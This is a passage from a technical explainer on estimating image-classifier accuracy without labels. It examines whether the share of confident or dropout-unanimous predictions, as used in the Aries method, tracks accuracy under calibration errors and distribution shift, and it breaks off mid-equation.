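# Whether the share of highly confident predictions tracks a neural network's accuracy

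## Accuracy, confidence and the problem of missing labels

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Its accuracy on a set of pictures is the fraction it labels correctly. Measuring accuracy requires the correct labels, which are usually unknown for the pictures a classifier receives in daily use. The network's outputs are easy to collect, however, and they show how confident it is in each label it picks. One can therefore count the pictures on which the network is highly confident and ask whether their share of the total rises and falls with its unmeasured accuracy.

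The share of highly confident predictions often tracks a network's accuracy, as long as the network stays the same and the new data differ only mildly from the old. In *Aries*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found a straight-line relation between the two in each of four image networks. But the line differs between networks, so the same share can correspond to very different accuracies. The relation also fails badly under some changes in the data.

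### From an input to a label

For each input a classifier computes one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into output probabilities, positive numbers that add up to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. If zⱼ is the score of class j, the probability of that class is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Suppose a network that classifies photographs as zebra, wildebeest or giraffe gives one photograph the scores 3, 1 and 0. These scores convert to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network's label is the class with the highest probability, here zebra, and that probability is the usual measure of its confidence. (Another measure is how often the network repeats its label when it is slightly altered.) The thresholded share is the fraction of a dataset's inputs whose confidence exceeds a set threshold.

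This arithmetic does not ensure that 0.84 matches the chance that the animal is a zebra. Doubling all three scores leaves the label unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98. A second network that differs from the first only in doubling every score gives every picture the same label, so its accuracy is the same, but more of its predictions may have confidence above 0.9.

In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) define accuracy as the number of inputs whose predicted label matches the true label, divided by the total number of inputs. The network produces the predicted labels, but the true labels have to come from another source, and obtaining them often takes a lot of work. Hu and colleagues cite a case in which experienced software developers needed more than 600 hours to label the code of four libraries.

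In general, no method can determine a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that identifying a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data from a new source is, in general, as hard as identifying the best possible classifier for those data. Any method that produces an estimate must therefore assume something about how the new data differ from the old, even if its designers don't state the assumption.

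### A classifier at 546 cameras

Ecologists who use camera traps, automatic cameras left in the field to photograph wildlife, face this problem. A single mid-sized British project produces tens of thousands of images a month, more than people can label by hand, according to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026). In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested one classifier, BioCLIP 2, on archived, labelled images from 546 camera traps. Its accuracy, averaged over species rather than images, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. An ecologist who sets up a new camera has to decide whether BioCLIP 2 is accurate enough there before anyone has labelled images from that camera.

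Jeon and colleagues plotted the classifier's average confidence at each camera against its accuracy there and found a moderate correlation, but many cameras were far from the trend. They concluded that confidence alone was not a reliable guide to whether the classifier would be accurate enough at a new site.

A classifier's published score also doesn't establish how accurate it will be on images from new places. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026) tested a classifier of African wildlife on held-out images from the same collection as its training data. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.991, a score that averages over species and penalises both missed animals and wrong names. On images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of them used in training, the full system of animal detector and classifier reached 0.902. A different model, YOLO26x, named the right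 species in only 54.7% of those images, mostly because it failed to find the animal. Two Kenyan sites already run YOLO26x, and at one of them an elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a community well. Fergus could measure these weaknesses because the test images were labelled.

### Calibration

If a network's confidence matched its accuracy, the missing labels would matter much less. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: if a network makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, we expect 80 to be correct. A network is perfectly calibrated if this match holds at every level of confidence. It is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if it is right more often.

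Suppose a network labels 100 pictures, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. Its average confidence is 0.78. If it is calibrated, 54 of the first group and 24 of the second are correct, so its accuracy is 78%, the same as its average confidence. If only 45 and 17 are correct, its accuracy is 62% and it is overconfident. If 58 and 32 are correct, its accuracy is 90% and it is underconfident. An observer without labels sees the same outputs in all three cases.

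The thresholded share is also the same in all three cases. At a threshold of 0.8, it is 60% whether accuracy is 62%, 78% or 90%. Even the calibrated network has a share 18 points below its accuracy, because calibration makes the *average* confidence equal to accuracy, not the share of inputs above a threshold. Converting a share into an accuracy takes a further rule, which has to come from labelled data.

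Real networks can be overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an early five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. For some years researchers thought large networks were normally overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found underconfidence in newer designs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and was underconfident, with a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of 9.4 percentage points. An older network, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate at 81.8% but better calibrated, with a gap of 3.8 points.

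A single overall figure can also hide errors that cancel. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident in predictions of common classes and underconfident in predictions of rare ones. The average may look right on the data at hand, but if the rare classes become common, the errors no longer cancel in the same way.

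### Distribution shift and the corrupted test sets

Such a change is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the process that produced the reference set (the labelled data used to set up an estimate) and the process that produced the target set (the new, unlabelled data). Moving a camera to another country changes the vegetation, the light and the animals. Even at a single site, Jeon and colleagues found large changes over time in the backgrounds and the mix of species.

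A shift can be harmless. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* explains that in chest radiography, monitoring software may detect a difference between new and old X-ray images that lies in features the classifier ignores. When a shift does lower accuracy, confidence tends not to fall as much, which is a problem for anyone relying on it. Hekler and colleagues found that shifts generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. This made the older, overconfident networks worse calibrated. It moved several of the newer, underconfident ones closer to calibration, but only because the increase offset some of their underconfidence.

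Correcting the network's calibration beforehand does not necessarily help either. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of networks for satellite images, fitted a standard correction on clear images and then applied it to cloudy ones. In one test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. Calibration is specific to a kind of data, so a network that is well calibrated on one kind may be poorly calibrated on another.

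To study this, researchers need shifted data whose labels they know, and they usually create it by corrupting labelled images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy image compression. Each type has five levels of severity, giving 75 altered versions of each image. The original labels remain valid because the corruptions don't change what object an image shows. The paper also provides one extra corruption for each of its four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and researchers who include these work with 19 types and 95 versions. Networks under test are not supposed to have trained on the corruptions.

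CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C apply the same method to two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and Tiny ImageNet with 200. Hu and colleagues used 13 corruption types found in both. Some of the shifts are very mild. ResNet20, one of their CIFAR-10 networks, was 87.4% accurate on the clean test pictures and between 76.4% and 87.2% accurate on the corrupted sets. The accuracy of DenseNet121, which they trained on Tiny ImageNet, fell much further, from 70.7% to between 36.2% and 58.3%.

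Much of the evidence about estimating accuracy without labels comes from these test sets, which are easy to produce and orderly, so it calls for some caution. *The dashboard says “perfect”*, an audit of label-free monitoring in software that detects network intrusions, points out that synthetic corruptions alter only the appearance of the inputs. In intrusion detection, the mix of classes and what attacks look like also change. A method that does well on 75 versions of the same photographs may have been tested on only one kind of shift.

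### Two questions and three statistics

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses in which the share might track accuracy. It might show which of several new datasets a given network does worse on, or which of several networks does best on a given dataset. The imaginary network with doubled scores shows why the share can succeed at one and fail at the other. Its confidence is inflated on every dataset, so its share may still fall with its accuracy as the data get harder. But when compared with the original network on one dataset, it may appear better even though the two are equally accurate.

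For the fixed network, researchers usually plot one point per dataset, with the share of highly confident predictions on one axis and accuracy on the other, and fit a straight line. R-squared is the fraction of the variance in accuracy accounted for by the line. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts accuracy no better than the mean does. On ImageNet-C, with a confidence threshold set using labelled data, Deng and colleagues obtained an R-squared of 0.977 for a Vision Transformer and 0.409 for ConvNeXt.

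Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and measures how well the two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. It does not require a linear relationship, and it suits choosing between networks, where the main aim is to find the best one.

Estimation error is the absolute gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and the true accuracy. Someone deciding whether a classifier is safe to use will care about this figure most, and neither of the other two reveals it. An invented example with one network and five datasets makes the point:

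| Dataset | Confident share (%) | True accuracy (%) | Error from reading the share as accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| C | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| E | 75 | 50 | 25 |

R-squared and the rank correlation are both exactly 1, yet the share differs from accuracy by 15 points on average, and the gap is largest where accuracy is lowest. Doubling the share and subtracting 100 would give the exact accuracy, but finding this formula requires labels, and it is specific to this network. Suppose a second network has a share of 75% on dataset D and an accuracy of 85%. Choosing the network with the higher share would favor the first, which has a share of 80% but an accuracy of only 60%.

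R-squared also depends on how widely the accuracies vary. If their typical distance from the line is 2 percentage points, R-squared is about 0.99 when the accuracies spread evenly over a range of 70 points and about 0.52 when the range is 10 points, although the line is equally useful for estimation in both cases. On a benchmark that runs from light haze to unrecognisable noise, the wide range of accuracies may therefore explain much of a high R-squared.

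A strong correlation can also mislead when the new dataset is unlike the ones used to fit the line. Deng and Zheng found this with a signal other than confidence. They made many altered copies of labelled pictures, with new backgrounds, rotations and changes of colour, and measured how far the network's internal features for each copy lay from those for the training pictures. Distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91. They then used the fitted line to predict accuracy on real collections. It predicted 50.1% for USPS, a set of handwritten digits, where the true accuracy was 64.1%, and 79.8% for photographs from the Caltech collection, where the true accuracy was 93.4%. The Caltech pictures have plain backgrounds and prominent objects, which makes them easy to classify but also very unlike the cluttered scenes of the training set. The line predicts lower accuracy at larger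 distances, so its estimate for them was too low.

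## Counting unanimous predictions with dropout

To find the confident predictions, Hu and colleagues had each network label every picture 50 times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. They then counted the pictures that got the same label all 50 times, rather than using output probabilities.

This random switching-off is called dropout. During training, each unit in a layer has a fixed probability, the dropout rate, of having its output set to zero, and the random selection is repeated throughout training. This keeps the network from relying too heavily on any single unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, but some researchers leave it on and treat agreement between the resulting predictions as a sign of confidence.

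Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a theoretical reason for leaving dropout on during prediction by showing that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Each dropout pass (one prediction with a random subset of units turned off) then behaves roughly like the prediction of another network that also fits the training data. If the passes disagree about an input, the training data don't determine its label. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubted this interpretation when the dropout rate isn't tuned on the training data, because a sensible approximation should depend on those data. They found it more plausible to treat the passes as predictions from many networks that share weights. This second interpretation suits Hu and colleagues'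 method, which by default uses a dropout rate of 0.5 for every network.

### From fifty labels to one share

To measure the unanimous share, one turns dropout on and runs each input through the network T times, with a fresh random draw of units each time. T is 50 by default in Aries, the accuracy estimator that Hu and colleagues built on this measurement. Each pass yields a label. One then finds the most frequent label and divides its count by T. If n_c(x) is the number of passes that give input x the label c, the label variation ratio is

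LVR(x) = max_c n_c(x) / T.

The unanimous share is the number of inputs whose ratio is exactly 1, divided by the number of inputs in the dataset.

The name is confusing because a ratio of 1 means no variation. Other papers, such as *Dropout Strikes Back* (2020), use "variation ratio" for one minus this fraction, so that 0 means full agreement.

Here is an invented example with five photographs and 50 passes:

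| Photograph | Zebra | Wildebeest | Giraffe | LVR | Unanimous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | yes |
| 3 | 49 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | no |
| 4 | 12 | 31 | 7 | 0.62 | no |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 17 | 0.36 | no |

The unanimous share is two out of five, or 40%. Photograph 3 doesn't count toward it because only 49 of its 50 passes agree, so it is treated the same as photograph 5, where the network is close to guessing. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, so photograph 2 would still count if it showed a zebra and the network were wrong in all 50 passes. Dropout passes can also agree on a wrong answer in medical software. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for testing programs that detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings, also measures agreement among dropout passes, and it classes a false alarm that recurs in four out of five passes as confident.

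On real data, most wrong predictions are not unanimous. Hu and colleagues counted 7,969 unanimous pictures in a set of 10,000 for VGG16, one of their two CIFAR-10 networks. On the clean test pictures, the network labeled 99.57% of the unanimous ones correctly. But VGG16 has an accuracy of about 91%, so it must also have labeled at least 1,170 of the 2,031 other pictures correctly. The share of unanimous pictures was about 12 points below accuracy because the unanimous pictures are the easy ones, and the network also labels many harder ones correctly.

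### Unstable labels and the decision boundary

Hu and colleagues explain the measure by a picture's distance from the decision boundary. A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is where two regions meet and their classes tie for the highest score. Switching off some units moves the boundary a little, which may change the label of a picture close to it but not of one far away. On this account, a picture with a low ratio is near the boundary and one with a ratio of 1 is far from it.

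One sentence in their paper reverses this, describing inputs with higher ratios as "closer to the decision boundary". This must be a slip, because the paper's definition associates inputs near the boundary with low ratios, and the rest of the argument depends on that association.

Even with the direction right, the ratio is only a proxy for distance. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved an inequality that shows what a change of label depends on. They altered the pictures rather than the network, but the proof uses only the scores before and after the change, so it applies to dropout as well. Call the gap between the highest and second-highest scores the margin, and let Δ be the list of changes in all the scores. If the label changes, then

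margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Take the photograph that scored 3 for zebra, 1 for wildebeest and 0 for giraffe. Its margin is 2. The smallest change that brings zebra and wildebeest level lowers one by 1 and raises the other by 1. That makes ‖Δ‖ equal to √2, and the right-hand side is exactly 2.

A label can therefore be stable under dropout because its margin is large or because the scores hardly move. Neither the margin nor the change in scores is a distance between pictures, so if dropout barely changes a network's scores, its predictions can be unanimous even for pictures very close to the boundary.

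Kalita and Singh also applied six mild alterations to each picture, such as a two-degree rotation or a slight blur, and recorded the fraction that left the label unchanged. This stability was only loosely related to the margin, with an average rank correlation of 0.55. The size of the change to the picture was a poor predictor of how many labels changed. JPEG compression altered CIFAR-10 pictures about half as much as a 10% increase in brightness did, yet it changed 21.7% of the labels, compared with 2.8% for brightness.

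Measuring the actual distance to the decision boundary takes a separate search for every picture. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) studied a 12-layer network that tells ships from planes. For each picture, they searched for the nearest point where the two classes tie, but they could not be certain that no nearer point existed. A common shortcut extrapolates from the slope of the network's output at the picture. It underestimated the distance by a factor of about 2 very near the boundary and sometimes 20 or more further away. Moving in the same direction until the two classes tied gave, on average, 1.06 times the true distance, so most of the shortcut's error came from assuming that the output keeps changing at the same rate. Hu and colleagues turned to dropout because the boundary is so hard to describe directly. Their measure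 can be useful without estimating distance well, as long as the unanimous share rises and falls with accuracy.

### How strict unanimity is

Suppose each pass gives an input its top label with probability p. The passes use independent random draws, so all T of them give that label with probability pᵀ. The table shows this probability for three of the values of T that Hu and colleagues tried.

| p | T = 10 | T = 50 | T = 150 |
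|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | under 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

With 50 passes, an input whose label changes in one pass out of 20 on average has only an 8% chance of counting as unanimous. For an even chance, the probability p that a single pass gives the input's usual label has to be about 0.986.

The expected share of unanimous inputs in a dataset is the mean of pᵀ over its inputs, so it depends heavily on T, the number of passes. Extra passes can only remove inputs from the unanimous group. For example, if 600 of 1,000 pictures have a p of 0.999, 300 have 0.99 and 100 have 0.90, the expected unanimous share for the same network is 90% with 10 passes, 75% with 50 and 58% with 150.

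Most other summaries of dropout passes settle down as T grows. The label variation ratio of a single input, for example, approaches p. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used the mean and standard deviation of 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. *Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (2021) tested between 2 and 100 passes and found that a certainty score came steadily closer to its 100-pass value up to about 40 passes and changed little after that. For measures like these, using 50 passes instead of 10 simply gives a more precise estimate, but for the unanimous share it sets a stricter standard, because all 50 passes must agree.

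Random variation between runs is a smaller concern. All 50 passes may agree on an input with a p of 0.99 in one run but not in the next, but such changes largely cancel out over a dataset. With 10,000 inputs and separate random draws for each, the standard deviation of the share of unanimous predictions across runs is at most half a percentage point.

The share of unanimous predictions also depends on the dropout rate. At a rate of zero, all passes are identical, so the share is 100% whatever the accuracy. Higher rates generally make the predictions vary more. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) tested rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on two networks, and in both the variance of the predictions rose with the rate. In *Rate-In*, Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) argue that one fixed rate can inject too much noise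 for some inputs and too little for others, and that some layers are more sensitive to noise than others. In their prostate scans, raising a constant rate from 1% to 16% blurred the map of uncertain areas until it hid the anatomy.

A unanimous share is therefore hard to interpret without the number of passes and the dropout rate. A share of 80% from 10 passes at a rate of 0.1 is not comparable with 80% from 50 passes at 0.5. One network's shares on different datasets can be compared if these settings match, but two networks may respond differently to the same rate, especially if their dropout layers are in different places. Hu and colleagues found that the dropout rate also affects the estimation error of Aries.

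### Unanimity and output probability

Unanimity has one clear advantage over a threshold on the output probability. Doubling all of a network's final scores may raise the share of predictions above the threshold, but it doesn't change the predicted label in any dropout pass, so the share of unanimous predictions stays the same.

A network can therefore be unanimous without giving any label a high probability. If every pass gives zebra a probability of about 0.40, wildebeest 0.35 and giraffe 0.25, the label variation ratio is 1, but the confidence in an ordinary run is only about 0.40. The top two pre-softmax scores differ by only 0.13, so the passes can all agree only if dropout barely changes that difference.

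A network can also give a high probability to a label that changes between dropout passes, as an experiment by Gal and Ghahramani shows. They trained a network on handwritten digits, rotated an image of the digit 1 in 12 steps and ran 100 dropout passes on each version. The network labelled the first five versions 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the middle images, the scores of the leading classes overlapped and the output probabilities varied enormously between passes. A single run might have shown a high probability for the label 5 without revealing this variation.

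Kalita and Singh compared stability under their six alterations with the ordinary output probability on 16 combinations of network and dataset. Stability was much worse at separating correct predictions from errors, scoring 0.700 against 0.876 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among predictions with a probability of at least 0.9, it was no better than chance, at 0.508. They concluded that stability mostly repeats the information in the output probability. Fifty dropout passes might do somewhat better, because six alterations allow only seven possible values. The test also concerned individual predictions, and a measure that is poor at finding single errors may still give a share that tracks accuracy across datasets. But 50 dropout passes take 50 times as much computation as an ordinary run, and these results give little reason to expect much benefit from them on clean data.

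Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On a set of retinal scans, one of the tested networks kept its label under 93% of the alterations on average but was right only 62% of the time.

### Mutants and ensembles

Repeated predictions can also come from mutants, which are randomly altered copies of a trained network. Hu and colleagues made theirs with five operations: adding noise to weights, shuffling the weights of a unit, setting a unit's output to zero, inverting a unit's activation, and swapping two units in the same layer. Each mutant replaces one dropout pass, and the formula for the ratio stays the same.

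Dropout also sets units' outputs to zero, but a network trained with dropout has already had to work with units missing, while it has had no such preparation for shuffled weights. Hu and colleagues give this as the reason Aries performed much worse with mutants than with dropout on Tiny ImageNet. They had set an accuracy threshold for the mutants, but a mutant can be about as accurate as the original and still have its decision boundary in very different places. The same concern applies to adding dropout to a network trained without it, which Zeevi and colleagues list as an existing technique.

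An earlier paper, *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018), defined a label change rate, the fraction of mutants whose label differs from the original network's. This rate was markedly higher for pictures that an attacker had altered to cause errors than for normal ones. The label variation ratio, by contrast, compares the mutants only with one another. If all 50 mutants agreed on a label that the original network did not give, both measures would be 1, which would indicate complete stability under the label variation ratio but complete instability under the label change rate.

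An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained each member on the full training data, with different random starting weights and a different shuffling of the data, and recommended five members by default. They averaged the members' output probabilities, but one can also count their labels. Unanimity among five is a much weaker condition than unanimity among 50. When p is 0.95, five votes are unanimous with probability 0.77, and 50 votes with probability 0.08. But the members share no weights, so they may disagree about a picture on which every dropout pass of a single network repeats the same mistake. Training them requires the original training data and several times the computation, so someone who has only the finished network cannot use an ensemble. Their agreement also describes the group, whereas the accuracy in question is usually that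 of one network.

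## The straight-line relation and what would produce it

Before building Aries, Hu and colleagues ran two checks on ResNet20 and VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10, and on ResNet101 and DenseNet121, trained on Tiny ImageNet. They ran each image through the network 50 times with dropout turned on.

For the first check, they split the test pictures at random into two halves and treated one as labelled and the other as new. They then grouped the pictures by label variation ratio, leaving out ratios below 0.4, which were very rare. Within each group, the network had similar accuracy on both halves. They concluded (Finding 1) that a network has similar accuracy on sets of data at similar distances from the decision boundary.

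This is weak evidence for such a general claim. Two random halves of one collection come from the same source, so apart from chance differences, their accuracies would match within each group however the pictures were grouped, even by file size. The same graphs also show that accuracy rises with the ratio, which is more informative. The random split can't show whether pictures with equal ratios have equal accuracy after a distribution shift.

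For the second check, they drew one graph per network, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and the unanimous share on the vertical. They reported a clear linear relationship as their Finding 2. The line in each graph is a least-squares fit for that network, but they gave no correlation coefficient or other measure of fit in the text.

The choice of axes also matters a little. A least-squares line with the share on the vertical axis minimises errors in the share, but someone estimating accuracy wants to minimise errors in accuracy. The two lines are the same only if the fit is perfect. With an R-squared of 0.8, using the first line to estimate accuracy gives a change in accuracy, for a given change in the share, that is 1.25 times as large as the line fitted to predict accuracy would give.

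### Which datasets the points stand for

Hu and colleagues describe the points only as data sets, both in the published paper and in its first version, *Efficient Testing of Deep Neural Networks via Decision Boundary Analysis* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022). The axes give a better clue to which data sets these are. Their labels are legible in the first author's doctoral thesis, *Label-Efficient Deep Learning Engineering* (Hu, 2023), which reprints the graphs. The table compares the range of those labels with the accuracies that Hu and colleagues list elsewhere for the clean test pictures and the 13 corrupted sets.

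| Network | Share axis (%) | Accuracy axis (%) | Accuracy on corrupted sets (%) | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 60–77.5 | 72–86 | 76.4–87.2 | 87.4 |
| VGG16 | 42.5–62.5 | 78–88 | 85.8–91.8 | 91.4 |
| ResNet101 | 18–30 | 50–62 | 50.2–63.9 | 74.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 17.5–32.5 | 37.5–57.5 | 36.2–58.3 | 70.7 |

For the two Tiny ImageNet networks, the clean accuracy is far beyond the end of the axis, so the points can't be samples of the clean test pictures and are almost certainly corrupted sets. For DenseNet121, the points closely match the 13 listed accuracies.

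The graph for VGG16 doesn't match the reported numbers. Five of the network's 13 corrupted sets have accuracies above 90%, beyond the graph's axis. Also, 7,969 of 10,000 pictures were unanimous, which is about 80%, far above the highest label of 62.5%. The graph probably shows harsher corruptions, a different dropout setting or another version of the network. *Source Code of Aries* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists the estimator, an example, the rival methods and figures for a later experiment, but no script for these graphs, so the published code can't confirm which explanation is right.

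The fit can be worked out without the graphs, from another set of published numbers. For every corrupted set, Hu and colleagues multiplied the clean accuracy by the ratio of the new unanimous share to the clean one, and reported how far the product was from the true accuracy. The product was too low in 48 of 52 cases. For ResNet101 on the pictures with altered contrast, the true accuracy was 50.18% and the product was 10.83 points lower, or 39.35%. Dividing the product by the clean accuracy of 74.09% shows that the unanimous share had fallen to 53% of its clean value.

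Doing this for all 13 sets gives an R-squared between share and accuracy of about 0.98 for ResNet101, 0.97 for ResNet20, 0.96 for DenseNet121 and 0.8 for VGG16. The direction of the error is ambiguous for a few CIFAR-10 sets, but this makes little difference. VGG16's value is lower mostly because its accuracies span only six points. They are typically about 0.9 points from the line, compared with 1.2 points for DenseNet121. So the linear relation holds in the published results, even though one of the graphs is doubtful.

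### The arithmetic behind the line

To see where a line could come from, divide a dataset into the inputs with unanimous predictions and the rest. Let s be the unanimous share, a₁ the accuracy on the unanimous inputs and a₀ the accuracy on the others. The accuracy on the whole dataset is then

accuracy = s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₀ = a₀ + (a₁ − a₀) × s.

This equation holds for any dataset and network. If a₁ and a₀ are the same for every dataset, it is also the equation of a straight line with intercept a₀ and slope a₁ − a₀. A harder dataset then has a smaller share of unanimous inputs, but accuracy within each group is unchanged.

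In the invented example below, datasets A, B and C meet this condition and D does not.

| Dataset | Unanimous share (%) | Accuracy on unanimous inputs (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 98 | 60 | 90.4 |
| B | 60 | 98 | 60 | 82.8 |
| C | 40 | 98 | 60 | 75.2 |
| D | 60 | 88 | 60 | 76.8 |

Between A and C, accuracy rises by 3.8 points for every 10-point rise in share. Dataset D has the same share as B, so the line gives an estimated accuracy of 82.8%. Its true accuracy is 6 points lower, because accuracy on the unanimous 60% of inputs has fallen by 10 points. In general, a change in a₁ changes overall accuracy by s times as much, and a change in a₀ changes it by 1 − s times as much. A fall in the accuracy of unanimous predictions therefore lowers overall accuracy most when the share is high.

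The slope can be negative. *SECURE-AI* (2026) examined a network that detects coughs in sound recordings, using 20 dropout passes. Certainty across the passes was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. Keeping only the half of the Coswara recordings on which the network was most confident lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, so the confident half was about 36 points less accurate than the other half. The study ranked predictions by certainty rather than counting unanimous ones, and it didn't plot a share across datasets. But if a₁ is below a₀ and both stay fixed, a larger share means lower accuracy.

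### Why constant accuracies can't explain every line

Since a₁ and a₀ are fractions between 0 and 1, the slope a₁ − a₀ can't exceed 1. If both are constant, accuracy therefore can't change faster than the share. In the graphs, DenseNet121's accuracy does change faster, varying by 22 points across the corrupted sets while the whole share axis covers fewer than 20.

Suppose, roughly as in the graph, that DenseNet121's accuracy is 38% when its share is 18% and 57% when its share is 32%. If 95% of unanimous predictions are correct in both cases, accuracy on the remaining pictures must rise from about 25% to about 39%. This is plausible because severe corruption both moves pictures out of the unanimous group and makes predictions on the remaining pictures less stable and more often wrong.

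Does a line survive if a₀ changes steadily with the share? Not exactly. If a₁ is fixed and a₀ = c + d × s, the equation becomes

accuracy = c + (a₁ − c + d) × s − d × s²,

which is a curve. The squared term disappears only if a₁ and a₀ both change in proportion to the share and by the same amount, so that the gap between them stays constant.

Over a short range, however, the curve is nearly straight. When d is 1, roughly its value in the DenseNet121 example, and the shares span 15 points, the curve stays within 0.6 points of the straight line joining its ends. DenseNet121's real points are typically about twice that far from their fitted line. A good linear fit over such a range is therefore weak evidence that a₁ and a₀ are constant, and little reason to extend the line to much higher or lower shares.

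### VGG16 on brightened pictures

In one comparison that Hu and colleagues report, VGG16 was right on 99.57% of its unanimous predictions for the clean CIFAR-10 pictures but on only 95.10% for the brightened ones, so a₁ is not constant. The network's accuracy on pictures with the same ratio changed after the shift, which contradicts Finding 1 if it is read as covering shifted data.

Yet VGG16's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 91.39% on the clean pictures to 91.41% on the brightened ones. The unanimous share can have changed by no more than about 1% of its value, because clean accuracy multiplied by the share ratio was only 0.65 points from the true accuracy on the brightened pictures. With 7,969 unanimous pictures in each set, the fall in a₁ means about 356 more errors among them. The network must have made about 356 fewer errors on the other 2,031 pictures, which would raise a₀ from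 about 59% to about 77%.

Without this rise in a₀, the brightened set would have had the same share of highly confident predictions but been about 3.6 points less accurate. It stayed close to the line because two opposing changes cancelled out.

Hu and colleagues report other counts consistent with this. Among pictures on which 30, 31 or 32 of the 50 passes agreed, VGG16 labelled 138 correctly in the brightened set and 69 in the clean set. Still, such large opposite changes are surprising when brightening left overall accuracy unchanged, and Hu and colleagues don't state whether all these figures come from the same run. If they do, the relation can hold for a particular dataset even when its simplest explanation is false, and no one could tell from the unlabelled data whether the changes would cancel again under the next shift.

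### Lines from a changing mix

A line can also arise when a₁ and a₀ are not constant. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, distinguishes between two types of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

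Covariate shift alone is not enough to produce a line. Each input keeps its chance of being labelled correctly, but the unanimous group may contain more inputs that the network confidently gets wrong, which lowers a₁. The two accuracies stay constant only if the make-up of each group also stays the same.

Label shift between two classes, by contrast, always gives an exact line. Suppose a network is unanimous on 90% of zebra pictures and labels 95% of them correctly, while it is unanimous on 50% of wildebeest pictures and labels 75% of them correctly. A collection with equal numbers of both has a share of 70% and an accuracy of 85%. If only a quarter of the pictures show zebras, the share is 60% and the accuracy 80%. Share and accuracy are both averages with the same weights, so every mix lies on the line between the two classes. Moreo describes a standard way to estimate class proportions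 that rests on the same reasoning. The method assumes that a classifier's true and false positive rates don't change, and corrects the raw count with a linear formula.

Such a line can slope up or down. If the network labelled 99% of the wildebeest correctly but was unanimous on only half of them, adding zebras would raise the share and lower the accuracy. With three or more classes, the points need not form a line unless the class proportions always change in the same direction.

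Label shift can't explain the lines that Hu and colleagues found, because every corrupted set contains the same pictures with the same labels. But the argument applies to a mix of any two fixed sources, such as daytime and night-time pictures from one camera. The relation should be a straight line as long as only the proportion of night-time pictures changes.

### One line for each network or one for all

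The claim that the relation holds "across architectures", meaning across different network designs, can mean two things. It may mean that each network has a line of its own:

accuracy = bᵢ + mᵢ × share,

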